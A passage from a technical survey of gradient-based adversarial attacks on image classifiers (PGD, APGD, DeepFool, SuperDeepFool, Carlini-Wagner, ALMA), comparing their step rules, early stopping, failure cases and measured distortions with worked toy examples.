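An attack can fail at budget ε even when an adversarial example exists within that budget. On the parabola, every L2 attack fails at a budget of 0.75, because d* is 0.784, but the single step also fails at 0.85, where adversarial examples do exist. The family's performance measure, the success probability as a function of ε, is therefore a lower bound on the fraction of images that have an adversarial example within the budget.

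Exact solvers can show how often PGD misses an adversarial example on small networks. Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for every image on which PGD had succeeded, and for others on which it had failed. PGD missed a larger share of images as ε grew, as expected, because a larger ball leaves more room for the loss to curve.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes a case in which PGD missed an adversarial image. The network still classified a handwritten 8 correctly under PGD's strongest attack, but an exact solver found an image in the same ball that the network classified as a 2. That image lay in a corner of the ball. PGD's step size didn't shrink enough, so the attack kept overshooting, and the projection sent it back and forth between the edges without reaching the corner. The image is one of the isolated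 points that Mądry and colleagues had allowed for.

Vanishing gradients also cause attacks to miss adversarial examples. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compared PGD with exact results on networks trained to be provably robust. Correcting for a loss of zero and for points where the network has no derivative changed the measured accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points, and in one case narrowed the gap to the proven bound to 0.46 points.

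Such gaps are small, but those networks had been trained to be easy to verify. Huang and colleagues found much larger gaps in 42 pretrained image networks, each with a newly trained linear classifier on top. They used an L2 budget of 0.25 and five random starts for each of two step sizes. Of the images that one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, had classified correctly, 60.1% survived the attack with 10 steps per run, but only 8.4% survived with 200. So the 10-step attack missed an existing adversarial example for at least 86% of the images that survived it. For another transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, the survival rate fell by only 2 percentage points under the same change.

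The survival rate after 10 steps did not predict which networks would collapse; its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006. Median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.811. If iteration already adds a lot on a network in 10 steps, it tends to add more with further steps. These results don't contradict Mądry and colleagues, who let each run continue until the loss had levelled off, but they show that 10 steps can be far too few to reach that point. The longer attack raised the total computing time from about 2 to 41 GPU-hours.

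### Spending the budget and stopping early

Target-distortion attacks tend to use their whole distortion budget because their objective doesn't favor smaller changes. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, even if a tenth of that would have been enough to fool the classifier. An iterative attack usually continues after the first misclassification until the image reaches the edge of the ε-ball.

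With a budget of 1.5 on the parabola, PGD₂ ends at a distortion of 1.5 and a score near −1.79. If it takes steps of 0.1 and stops at the first error, it stops on the ninth step, at a distortion of 0.890 and a score of −0.020. That distortion is 14% above the minimum of 0.784. Smaller steps would help only a little, since steepest descent with infinitely small steps still crosses the boundary at 0.861. Stopping early avoids the distortion that the attack would add after success, but it doesn't correct the path the attack took to get there.

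A loss that equals the margin while the true class has the highest score, and zero afterwards, has the same effect. Its gradient becomes zero once the image is misclassified, so the attack stops changing the image.

Stopping early never makes a successful attack fail. It can prevent a failure when the program returns only its final image, because a later step might cross back over the boundary. However, the resulting error is weaker, with a margin barely below zero. An attacker can also lower the distortion by searching over budgets, which *Walking on the Edge* describes as effective but computationally demanding.

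Stopping PGD as soon as it succeeds saves a lot of computation. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 models trained to resist attacks, using L∞ steps of ε/4 and a cap of 1,000 iterations. When PGD succeeded, it took a median of three steps on eleven of the models and two on the other. Three steps of ε/4 can change a pixel value by at most three quarters of the budget, so at least half of these successes didn't use the full budget. Yet the PGD implementations in three popular software libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) ran every iteration without checking for success along the way.

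### Automatic step sizes: APGD

With a fixed step size, large steps explore the ball quickly but overshoot, as in the corner case above, while small steps may never leave the neighbourhood of the starting point. Croce and Hein found that fixed-step PGD usually improves little after the first few iterations. They designed Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size automatically, so the number of iterations is the only setting.

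APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ball. At fixed checkpoints it decides whether to halve it. For a run of 100 iterations, their formula puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the first phase is long and the later ones are short. APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss;
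- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best image found so far. It also uses momentum, so each update combines the new gradient step (with a weight of 0.75) and the previous movement (with a weight of 0.25). With more iterations, APGD explores for longer, so its loss improves more slowly at first but ends up better.

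Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 L∞ models with the cross-entropy loss, on 37 with the margin loss and on 35 with the DLR loss. Most of the exceptions were models with unreliable gradients, on which very large steps of 2ε worked best throughout. Two versions of APGD became part of AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that they proposed in the same paper as a minimum test for new defences.

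### Ending runs that cycle

Stopping PGD as soon as it succeeds does not shorten the runs that fail, and on a well-defended model those runs take up almost all the computation. Doldo and colleagues found a way to end many of them early without affecting the outcome.

The method relies on PGD being deterministic after its start. With a fixed step size and no momentum, the next image depends only on the current one. If the attack returns to an earlier image, it will repeat the same sequence forever without succeeding, because the run would have stopped at any misclassified image. The program therefore stores a hash, or short numerical fingerprint, of each perturbation and ends the run when one recurs.

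The sign step and the projection make exact repetition common, even in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose a pixel value would do the most damage at 0.503, and steps of 0.01 have brought it to 0.50. The next step takes it to 0.51, and the one after that takes it back to 0.50. Many other values sit at the limit of their range, where each step pushes them out and the projection returns them. The whole image then alternates between two states. Doldo and colleagues saw many such cycles of length two, along with longer ones, mostly on the small CIFAR images.

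Cycle detection did not change the measured accuracy of any of the 12 models. It cut the number of iterations by 90% to 92% on four of the five ImageNet models and by 42% on the fifth. For one ImageNet model, the total fell from 29.1 million iterations to 2.7 million. The reductions on the three CIFAR-10 models were 46%, 95% and 96%. On the four CIFAR-100 models, the reduction was about 96% for two and less than 2% for the other two, whose runs rarely cycled within 1,000 iterations. The iteration counts imply that the baseline already stopped each run when the attack succeeded, so these savings are in addition to those from early stopping.

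A cycle shows only that PGD will never succeed from that start with that step size. In the corner example, cycle detection would end the run sooner but leave the same wrong impression, while smaller steps might reach the corner. The time saved can be used for a new random start, but restarting after each cycle lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 points in a test on seven CIFAR models with 500 iterations per image.

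In the same test, Doldo and colleagues found fixed-step PGD stronger than APGD on five of the seven models, by between 7 and 12 points on four of them. This is hard to reconcile with Croce and Hein's results, in which APGD was stronger on most models and the averages differed by only a point or two. The two comparisons used largely different models, and Doldo and colleagues ran APGD without any tuning, but neither difference clearly explains gaps this large. Someone testing a defence doesn't have to resolve the disagreement, because an error found by either attack is a real error, and running both can only tighten the estimate.

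*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) reduces the computation in each step instead of the number of steps. As PGD converges, the values inside the network change less and less between iterations. The paper's method, Spiking-PGD, recomputes a layer only when its input has changed by more than a threshold, and otherwise reuses the earlier output. Its success rates were similar to or higher than those of existing attacks, with less computation. Unlike cycle detection, it alters the path of the attack, so it can't guarantee the same result as ordinary PGD on every image.

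## Fixing success: DeepFool

Unlike PGD, DeepFool does not need a preset distortion budget or step size. At each step it estimates the distance to the decision boundary and moves the image that far, and it stops as soon as the classifier makes an error. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues released it in November 2015 and presented it at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2016.

### The step for two classes

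For a linear classifier with two classes, the shortest change that reaches the boundary is r = −f(x)w/‖w‖₂². A network's score f is not linear, but near the current image xₖ it is approximately

f(xₖ + r) ≈ f(xₖ) + gₖ·r,

where gₖ is the gradient of f at xₖ. DeepFool treats this approximation as if it were the classifier. The shortest r that brings the right-hand side to zero follows from the linear formula, with gₖ in place of w:

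rₖ = −f(xₖ)gₖ/‖gₖ‖₂².

Its length is |f(xₖ)|/‖gₖ‖₂, so the image moves far when the score is high and the slope gentle. The attack then runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the score and its gradient at xₖ.
3. Add rₖ to the image.
4. If the prediction is still right, return to step 2.
5. Add up all the steps and multiply the total by 1.02.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this is Newton's method for finding the zeros of a function, applied to one equation with many unknowns. The method converges to a point on the boundary, where f is zero, but the image must cross the boundary to be misclassified. The final multiplication, called the overshoot, pushes the image across.

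Whether the attack needs the overshoot depends on how f curves. Every step ends beyond the boundary if f lies below its linear approximation, as it does for the parabola, and falls short if f lies above it. Reversing the curvature of the parabola gives f = 1 − x₁ + x₂². From (0, 0.1), where the score is 1.01, three steps bring the score to 0.038, 0.00005 and 6 × 10⁻¹¹, but it never drops below zero. Multiplying the total perturbation by 1.02 then lowers the score to about −0.019, so the classifier makes an error. A program therefore has to check the prediction with the overshoot included, or it would continue until rounding errors or a step limit ended the run.

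### The step for many classes

With more than two classes, let fⱼ be the true class's logit minus the logit of class j, and gⱼ the gradient of that gap. Linearising every gap gives one flat boundary per wrong class. Together these boundaries enclose a polyhedron, inside which the linearised classifier still predicts the true class. The shortest way out is perpendicular to the nearest face. DeepFool therefore computes fⱼ/‖gⱼ‖₂ for every wrong class, picks the class with the smallest value, and moves the image by

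r = −fⱼgⱼ/‖gⱼ‖₂².

DeepFool repeats the whole calculation at the new image, where a different class may be nearest. In the earlier example, the boundary with the second-placed class is at a distance of 0.2 and the boundary with the third-placed class is at 0.1. DeepFool would move towards the third-placed class because its boundary is closer, while an attack that lowers the margin would start by moving towards the second-placed class.

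For L∞, the distance becomes fⱼ/‖gⱼ‖₁ and the step becomes −fⱼ sign(gⱼ)/‖gⱼ‖₁. With two classes, this is an FGSM step on the score, except that DeepFool calculates its length instead of taking it from the user.

Calculating a gradient for every class takes a lot of computation. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) gives the total as 2CK forward and backward passes for C classes and K steps, where K is typically about three. With K = 3, that is 60 passes for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. The version of DeepFool in the CleverHans software library, described in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), lets the user limit the number of classes it considers.

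### A measure of robustness

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool to measure a classifier's robustness, which they define as the minimal distortion divided by the L2 norm of the image, averaged over many images. Measuring it requires an attack that finds near-minimal perturbations quickly enough for large networks.

DeepFool did well by the standards of 2015. On a CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's norm and took 1.1 seconds per image to compute, while those of Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged only 0.19%.

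FGSM looked much worse, at 12% on the CIFAR-10 network and 4.7% on GoogLeNet, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. The researchers gave every image the same ε, the smallest that made the classifier wrong on 90% of them, so most images received more distortion than they needed. They also measured the perturbations in L2, although FGSM is an L∞ attack. When they repeated the test in L∞ on four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's.

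DeepFool's perturbations can be smaller than another attack's without being minimal. Each step is the shortest one from the current image out of the linearised region. DeepFool stops at the first misclassification and never compares the total perturbation with the distance from the original image to other parts of the decision boundary.

That is why Zhang and colleagues classify DeepFool as a target-success attack. Other researchers classify it by its aim, as a minimum-norm attack.

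### Too far and in the wrong direction

On the classifier f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₁ − x₂², DeepFool finishes in one step. At the original point (0, 0.1), the score is 0.99 and the gradient is (−1, −0.2), so the step is

0.99/1.04 × (1, 0.2) ≈ (0.952, 0.190),

with a length of about 0.971. It ends at (0.952, 0.290), where f ≈ −0.036. The classifier is already wrong, and the overshoot only lengthens the perturbation further, to 0.990.

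The minimum is 0.784, so even without the overshoot the perturbation is 24% too long. Of this excess, 0.033 comes from stepping too far, since the same line crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.938. The other 0.154 comes from stepping in the wrong direction, since the nearest boundary point lies on a different line.

A binary search along the line between the original and the altered image corrects the first error by finding the crossing point, and it needs only forward passes. No search along that line can correct the second error, and smaller steps would correct only part of it, as the PGD₂ example showed.

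Under L∞, only the first error occurs in this example. DeepFool raises both values by 0.825, 47% more than the minimum of 0.562. But the direction is right, so a binary search would recover the exact minimum.

The wrong direction matters less near the boundary. Brau and colleagues prove that a sufficiently smooth classifier has a zone around its boundary where following the gradient in a straight line gives a distance close to the minimum. There, the gradient at the image is nearly parallel to the gradient at the nearest boundary point. Suppose the original image lay halfway between (0, 0.1) and its nearest boundary point. The minimum distance would be 0.392, and the line along the gradient would cross the boundary at a distance of 0.405, so the excess from the wrong direction would fall from 20% to about 3%.

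### The same errors in networks

*Revisiting DeepFool* tests for both errors in image classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli, one of its researchers, had also helped design the original attack. Abdollahpour, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) published the revised work at NeurIPS as *SuperDeepFool*, named after the improved attack it introduces.

One experiment tested whether DeepFool overshoots the decision boundary by running it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against a ResNet-18 and multiplying each perturbation by a factor γ between 0.2 and 1. A minimal perturbation ends exactly on the boundary, so shrinking it should restore the correct classification, and the share of misclassified images should fall sharply as soon as γ drops below 1. The sharp fall instead came near γ = 0.9, so many of the perturbations were about a tenth longer than necessary in their own direction.

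The test for direction uses the earlier condition that the smallest perturbation is parallel to the gradient where it ends. That gradient is perpendicular, or normal, to the boundary, so the cosine of the angle between a minimal perturbation and the normal is 1, ignoring sign. DeepFool's cosine on the parabola is 0.95, an angle of about 18°. On CIFAR-10 networks, the researchers found 0.89 for LeNet, a small early design, but 0.21 for a Wide ResNet and 0.14 for ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 angle is 82°, so those perturbations ran almost parallel to the boundary where they crossed it.

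The two-dimensional example thus makes DeepFool look better than it is on modern networks. With thousands of pixel values, a perturbation can include a lot of movement that doesn't bring the image closer to the boundary.

### SuperDeepFool's projection step

SuperDeepFool uses the normal to correct the direction. It first runs DeepFool until the classifier makes an error, at an image x̃. It then computes w, the gradient at x̃ of the gap between the new class and the true one, and replaces the image with

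x + ((x̃ − x)·w/‖w‖₂²)w.

The projection keeps only the part of the perturbation that runs along w. The new perturbation starts at the original image x, so it leaves out useless movement from earlier steps. If the new image is still misclassified, the attack stops. Otherwise it runs DeepFool from the new image and projects again.

On the parabola, w is parallel to (1, 0.581). Projecting DeepFool's perturbation (0.952, 0.190) onto that line gives (0.795, 0.461), which has length 0.919. The score there is about −0.110, so the attack stops after one round. A binary search back to the boundary shortens the perturbation to 0.841, which is 7% above the minimum, compared with 20% for DeepFool after the same search.

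Projection alone would not work as an attack. Each projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of its angle with the normal. *Revisiting DeepFool* proves that repeated projections either align the perturbation with the normal or shrink it to zero. The DeepFool steps move the image back towards misclassification when projection has brought it too close to the original.

The researchers also varied how often the two kinds of step alternate. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool had a median L2 distortion of 0.15 and used 14 gradients per image. Projecting after every DeepFool step lowered the median to 0.13 but used 22 gradients. Running DeepFool until the network misclassified the image before each projection lowered it to 0.10 with 32 gradients, and this became the standard version.

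The table compares DeepFool (DF) and SuperDeepFool (SDF) on larger networks. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples, and interval bound propagation is a training method intended to make a network provably robust.

| Network and training | DF success | DF median L2 | DF gradients | SDF success | SDF median L2 | SDF gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, ordinary | 100% | 0.26 | 14 | 100% | 0.09 | 25 |
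| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16, ordinary | 98.2% | 0.29 | 19 | 100% | 0.10 | 32 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.1% | 0.31 | 23 | 100% | 0.09 | 37 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarial | 98.8% | 1.36 | 34 | 100% | 0.80 | 49 |
| MNIST, interval bound propagation | 93.4% | 5.31 | 43 | 100% | 1.37 | 52 |

On the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, DeepFool's median is nearly three times SuperDeepFool's, and the extra accuracy takes 11 gradients per image. The gradient counts for ImageNet are too low to include a separate gradient for each of the thousand classes, so DeepFool in its original form would need many more. SuperDeepFool's medians are not proven minima either. On the MNIST network, a slower attack that used 1,000 gradients reached a median of 1.26.

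The cosines are also consistent with this. SuperDeepFool raised them from 0.14 to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and from 0.21 to 0.80 on the Wide ResNet. On LeNet, where DeepFool's direction was already good, the cosine rose only from 0.89 to 0.92.

A further experiment, which adds a search back to the boundary at the end of each attack, can separate the two errors on networks, as on the parabola. The amount by which this search reduces DeepFool's distortion is the part that came from going too far. The remaining difference between DeepFool's distortion and SuperDeepFool's is a lower bound on the part that came from a wrong direction, since the true minimum may be smaller still.

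| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool | DeepFool with search | SuperDeepFool with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial training, first model | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Adversarial training, second model | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Adversarial training, third model | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

On the network with ordinary training, going too far added 0.03 and the wrong direction added at least 0.07. On the third adversarially trained model, going too far added more than the wrong direction did, 0.23 compared with 0.09. DeepFool's 0.19 in the first row doesn't match the 0.26 reported elsewhere for a network of the same design, so it is safer to compare figures within each table than between them.

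Boundary curvature may partly explain why DeepFool performs differently on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured the curvature of CIFAR-10 networks' decision boundaries near test images. The boundary curved more in directions found by an attack than in random ones, and adversarial training made it flatter. DeepFool's linear approximation should hold over a longer distance on a flatter boundary. On ResNet-50, its median perturbation was 3.4 times as large as SuperDeepFool's after ordinary training but only 1.7 times as large after adversarial training. The relation is loose, however, since the ratio was 3.9 on the MNIST network, which was also trained for robustness.

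DeepFool's excess varies so much that it can distort comparisons between classifiers. *Revisiting DeepFool* describes a ResNet-18 trained with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. With max-pooling, DeepFool's median distortion more than doubled, from 0.40 to 0.90, but SuperDeepFool's rose only 31%, from 0.16 to 0.21. Most of the apparent gain in distance to the boundary therefore came from DeepFool performing worse on the network with max-pooling.

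Researchers still measure worst-case robustness with DeepFool, as in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026). Its distances are valid upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but a larger bound doesn't establish that a classifier is more robust.

### When DeepFool fails

Even with unlimited steps, DeepFool does not always succeed, because its loop may never end.

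A classifier with a single input value is enough to show this. Let its score be f(x) = x³ − 2x + 2, with the original input at x = 0 and no pixel limits. The classifier makes an error for any x below about −1.77. At 0 the score is 2 and the slope is −2, so DeepFool moves to x = 1. There the score is 1 and the slope is 1, so it moves back to 0. The attack alternates between the two points forever. The overshoot doesn't help, because the score at 1.02 is still positive.

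Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, give conditions that rule out such cases for the two-class step. They concern a ball around the original image x₀:

- the gradient is at least μ long everywhere in the ball, for some μ > 0;
- between any two points in the ball, the gradient changes by at most L times their distance;
- L|f(x₀)|/(2μ²) is less than 1;
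- the ball is large enough to contain the attack's path, for which the theorem gives an explicit bound.

Under these conditions, the steps converge very quickly to a point where f = 0, because the bound on the score roughly squares at each step. Informally, the score must start low, the slope must be steep and the curvature must be mild. The cubic example fails the slope condition because its slope is zero at x ≈ 0.82, between the two points that DeepFool visits.

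The parabola barely meets the conditions. With μ = 1 and L = 2, the quantity in the third condition is 0.99. If the original were (−0.5, 0.1) instead, that quantity would be 1.49 and the condition would fail, yet DeepFool would still cross the boundary in one step. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. Polyak and Tremba also say they cannot guarantee that the solution is the one closest to the start. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only a boundary point at some distance, and the overshoot is still needed to produce the error.

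*Revisiting DeepFool* has its own convergence result, with similar assumptions about the gradient. Its stated condition compares a distance with a squared distance, so measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 could change whether it holds. Polyak and Tremba's condition doesn't have this problem. The proof in *Revisiting DeepFool* also uses a different bound from the one in its stated condition.

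Neither result covers most networks in use. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so there is usually no finite L. The gradient can also be zero over whole regions, in which case there is no positive μ. With more than two classes, the nearest linearised boundary can change from one step to the next. DeepFool's derivation also ignores pixel limits, so clipping the final image to the valid range can undo the misclassification.

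In the table above, DeepFool failed on 6.6% of the images for the MNIST network and 1.2% for the adversarially trained ImageNet network. It also failed on 0.9% and 1.8% for two networks with ordinary training, so unusual defences are not the only cause. The L∞ version failed on 3.3% and 2.6% of images for two robust CIFAR-10 networks.

These failures happened because the search missed misclassified images that did exist. SuperDeepFool, which begins with the same kind of steps, found one for every image in the same L2 tests. But SuperDeepFool isn't guaranteed to succeed either. The researchers proved local results for each of its two kinds of step, but not for their combination. A targeted version succeeded on only 98.2% of images, and they left the cause for future work.

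Implementations allow for DeepFool failing. The CleverHans version limits the number of iterations, and the procedure in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) stops when the prediction changes or it reaches its step limit. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, needed every image's distance to the decision boundary because they were tracking how the boundary moved during training. When DeepFool found no small adversarial perturbation, they added random noise to the image and tried again until it found one.

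Attacks in this family therefore stop once they succeed, but they aren't guaranteed to succeed. When PGD fails, it may be because no error exists within its budget. DeepFool has no budget, so if the classifier gets any valid image wrong, a failure means that the search missed it.

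## Seeking the least distortion: from penalty methods to attacks that follow the boundary

DeepFool stops at the first error, but a target-optimality attack keeps looking for a smaller distortion that still causes one. This is harder than staying within a distortion budget. If an image leaves the allowed ball around the original, PGD can return it with a simple projection, but no such formula returns an image to the misclassified region, because that region's shape is unknown. The earliest attacks in this family replaced the misclassification constraint with a penalty, and the later ones differ mainly in how they avoid choosing the penalty's weight.

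### The first penalty attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They wanted the smallest L2 change that makes a network predict a chosen class. Since they couldn't solve that problem directly, they minimised a weighted sum instead. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use, the problem is to

minimise λ‖x′ − x‖₂² + ℓ(x′), with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

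The weight λ determines how heavily distortion is penalized. If λ is too large, the solution stays close to the original and the classifier still labels it correctly, but if λ is too small, the solution may be more distorted than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem for several values of λ and looks for the largest one that still causes an error.

Papers write this sum in different ways. Here λ always multiplies the squared distortion. Szegedy and colleagues used the norm instead of its square. They described a search for the smallest successful weight, but their weight multiplies the distortion, so the largest successful weight gives the least distortion. Carlini and Wagner multiply the loss by a constant c and leave the distortion unweighted. Dividing the whole sum by λ doesn't change where its minimum lies, so their c is 1/λ.

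For each λ, the attack runs a version of L-BFGS that enforces the pixel limits. L-BFGS uses recent gradients to estimate a function's curvature and choose better steps. Against AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two steps of an 8-bit file. On two small networks for handwritten digits, the attack reduced accuracy to zero at an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel value. The networks still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise more than fifteen times as large.

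Szegedy and colleagues note that the method would be exact if the loss were convex, which it isn't for neural networks. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, causes a further problem because it never reaches zero, so the attack can always lower it a little by moving deeper into the wrong class. For example, in the two-dimensional classifier from the earlier sections, f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₁ − x₂² with the original at (0, 0.1), the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^f) if f is the difference between two logits. Only the weight λ ≈ 0.577 then puts the minimum of the sum at the nearest boundary point, 0.784 from the original. At λ = 0.3 the minimum is 1.22 away, 55% too far.

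### The Carlini–Wagner attack

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum but changed the loss, the handling of pixel limits and the optimiser. Their L2 attack became the standard one in this family.

The loss is based on logits. In its untargeted form it is

ℓ(x′) = max(margin of x′, −κ),

where κ sets how confidently wrong the classifier must be. With the usual κ = 0, this is the earlier loss that equals the margin until the classifier errs and zero afterwards, known as a hinge loss. The targeted form replaces the margin with the highest logit of any other class minus the logit of the chosen class.

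Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. On MNIST with randomly chosen target classes, the hinge loss on logits gave an average L2 distortion of 3.47, compared with 4.35 for cross-entropy. They attribute the difference to how much the gradient's size changes during the attack. For cross-entropy, it averaged about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly 500,000 times larger. A λ small enough to let the attack leave the original image is therefore far too small near the boundary, where the loss overwhelms the distortion term.

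A change of variable takes care of the pixel limits. The attack writes each pixel value as

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and optimises w, which can be any real number. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, x′ always lies between 0 and 1. Clipping the image after each step would interfere with optimisers that have momentum, because it changes the image without their taking account of it. Clipping inside the loss has another drawback: once a value is outside the range, its gradient is zero and the optimiser may never bring it back. A pixel value of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so the actual program stretches the range very slightly.

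The full attack runs as follows.

1. Choose a value of λ.
2. Start from the w that corresponds to the original image, or to a random point near it.
3. Minimise the weighted sum with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable.
4. Record every misclassified image along the way and keep the one with the least distortion.
5. If there was one, raise λ. Otherwise lower it. Return to step 2.
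6. After the last search step, round the best image to 8-bit values.

For each image and target class, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 steps of binary search with 10,000 iterations each. Plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam found equally good solutions, but Adam was much faster. It came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. Using the largest successful λ gave a result within 5% of the best over all values of λ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

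### Which weights give the exact answer

With the hinge loss, the attack no longer depends on a single correct λ. On the parabola, every λ below about 1.153 puts the minimum of the weighted sum exactly at the nearest boundary point, and every larger λ fails.

Let D be the distance from the original. The attack minimises λD² + max(f, 0), and in the region of the true class this equals λD² + f. For λ > 1, the function λD² + f is bowl-shaped, with its lowest point at

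x₁ = 1/(2λ), x₂ = 0.1λ/(λ − 1).

When λ is very large, this point is very close to the original. As λ falls, the point moves towards the boundary and reaches the nearest boundary point, (0.434, 0.753), at λ₀ = 1/(2 × 0.4336) ≈ 1.153.

| λ | Carlini and Wagner's c | Minimum of the weighted sum | Distortion | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | (0.250, 0.200) | 0.269 | 0.710 |
| 1.2 | 0.833 | (0.417, 0.600) | 0.651 | 0.223 |
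| 1.16 | 0.862 | (0.431, 0.725) | 0.759 | 0.043 |
| 1.15 or less | 0.870 or more | (0.434, 0.753) | 0.784 | 0 |

When λ is above λ₀, the lowest point of the bowl lies in the true class's region, where the classifier is still correct. The hinge can only raise the sum above the bowl, so that point also minimizes the sum.

At λ₀ the bowl is lowest at the nearest boundary point, where f = 0 and D = d*, so f ≥ λ₀(d*² − D²) everywhere. The nearest boundary point remains the minimum for every positive λ below λ₀. Compared with it, a point closer to the original lowers the distortion term by λ(d*² − D²) but raises the loss by at least λ₀(d*² − D²), which is more. A point farther away has a larger distortion term and no lower loss. Without the hinge, the loss would continue to fall beyond the boundary, so the minimum at λ = 1.1 would be 1.10 from the original, and for λ ≤ 1 there would be no minimum.

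The threshold has a simple general form. At the nearest boundary point, the gradient of the distortion term has length 2λd*, and the gradient g of the margin points the opposite way along the same line. If 2λd* is larger than ‖g‖₂, moving back into the true class's region lowers the sum. So λ can't exceed

‖g‖₂/(2d*).

This gives 1.153 for the parabola and 5/(2 × 0.2) = 12.5 for the earlier linear classifier with w = (3, 4). On a network, this value is only an upper limit, since the sum might be lower somewhere else. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises the limit tenfold.

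### Why the search is slow

The attacker doesn't know d* or the gradient at the nearest boundary point, and both vary between images. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), Rony, Hafemann and colleagues recorded the best constant that the Carlini–Wagner attack found for each MNIST image. These constants ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, so the best λ ranged from 1/32 to 2,048.

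A tiny λ is below the threshold for nearly every image, but the calculation above gives only the location of the minimum, not how long an optimiser takes to reach it. Suppose plain gradient descent minimises the sum on the parabola, with steps of 0.1 times the gradient. With λ = 1, the image first crosses the boundary at step 31, at a distance of 0.796. The hinge loss is zero there, so only the distortion term acts, and the next step takes the image back to (0.400, 0.596), well inside the true class's region. The loss then pushes it out again, and it crosses at steps 39 and 46, the last time at a distance of 0.785, within 0.2% of the minimum.

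With λ = 0.1, the image crosses the boundary much sooner, at step 9, but at a distance of 0.915. The loss dominates at first, so distortion has little effect on the path. Beyond the boundary, the pull towards the original is ten times weaker for the same distortion, and the image moves slowly along the boundary towards the point nearest the original. After 46 steps, the best distance is still 0.831, 6% above the minimum.

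Because of these oscillations, the last image may well be one that the classifier gets right, so the attack has to keep the best successful image it has found. Carlini and Wagner saw the same trade-off on MNIST. With λ above 10 the attack rarely succeeded, and with λ below 1 it always succeeded but became less effective. A good λ lies just below an unknown threshold, and each guess requires a new optimisation. In Rony and colleagues' tests with nine search steps, the attack used an average of 54,007 gradients on MNIST and 21,309 on ImageNet, even though it could end a search step early.

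### Adjusting the weight during the run

One way to avoid restarting is to change the weight after every step. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, adapted a standard method of constrained optimisation and called the result ALMA. It minimises the distortion plus a penalty function P(h), where h is a rescaled margin similar to the DLR loss. The slope of P at h = 0 is a multiplier μ, which corresponds roughly to 1/λ. After each step, ALMA computes the slope of P at the current h and moves μ towards it:

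μ_new = 0.9μ + 0.1P′(h).

The multiplier tends to rise while the classifier is right and fall while it is wrong. A second parameter controls how sharply the penalty grows. ALMA raises this parameter if the attack has not found a misclassification and h has stopped improving.

The textbook method solves each weighted problem almost completely before updating μ, which would again take too many iterations. Updating μ at every step is faster but makes it jump. On one MNIST image, these jumps led to a final L2 distortion of 2.13, which the averaging in the formula lowered to 1.71. ALMA can also minimise distances other than norms, including a measure of colour difference designed to match human vision.

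*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) describes the same trade-off as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation to lower the weighted sum, and the other changes the weight to raise it. While the classifier is right, the second player can raise the sum by putting more weight on the loss. The attack updates the perturbation and the weight at every step. Its loss is log(1 + e^margin), a smooth version of the hinge.

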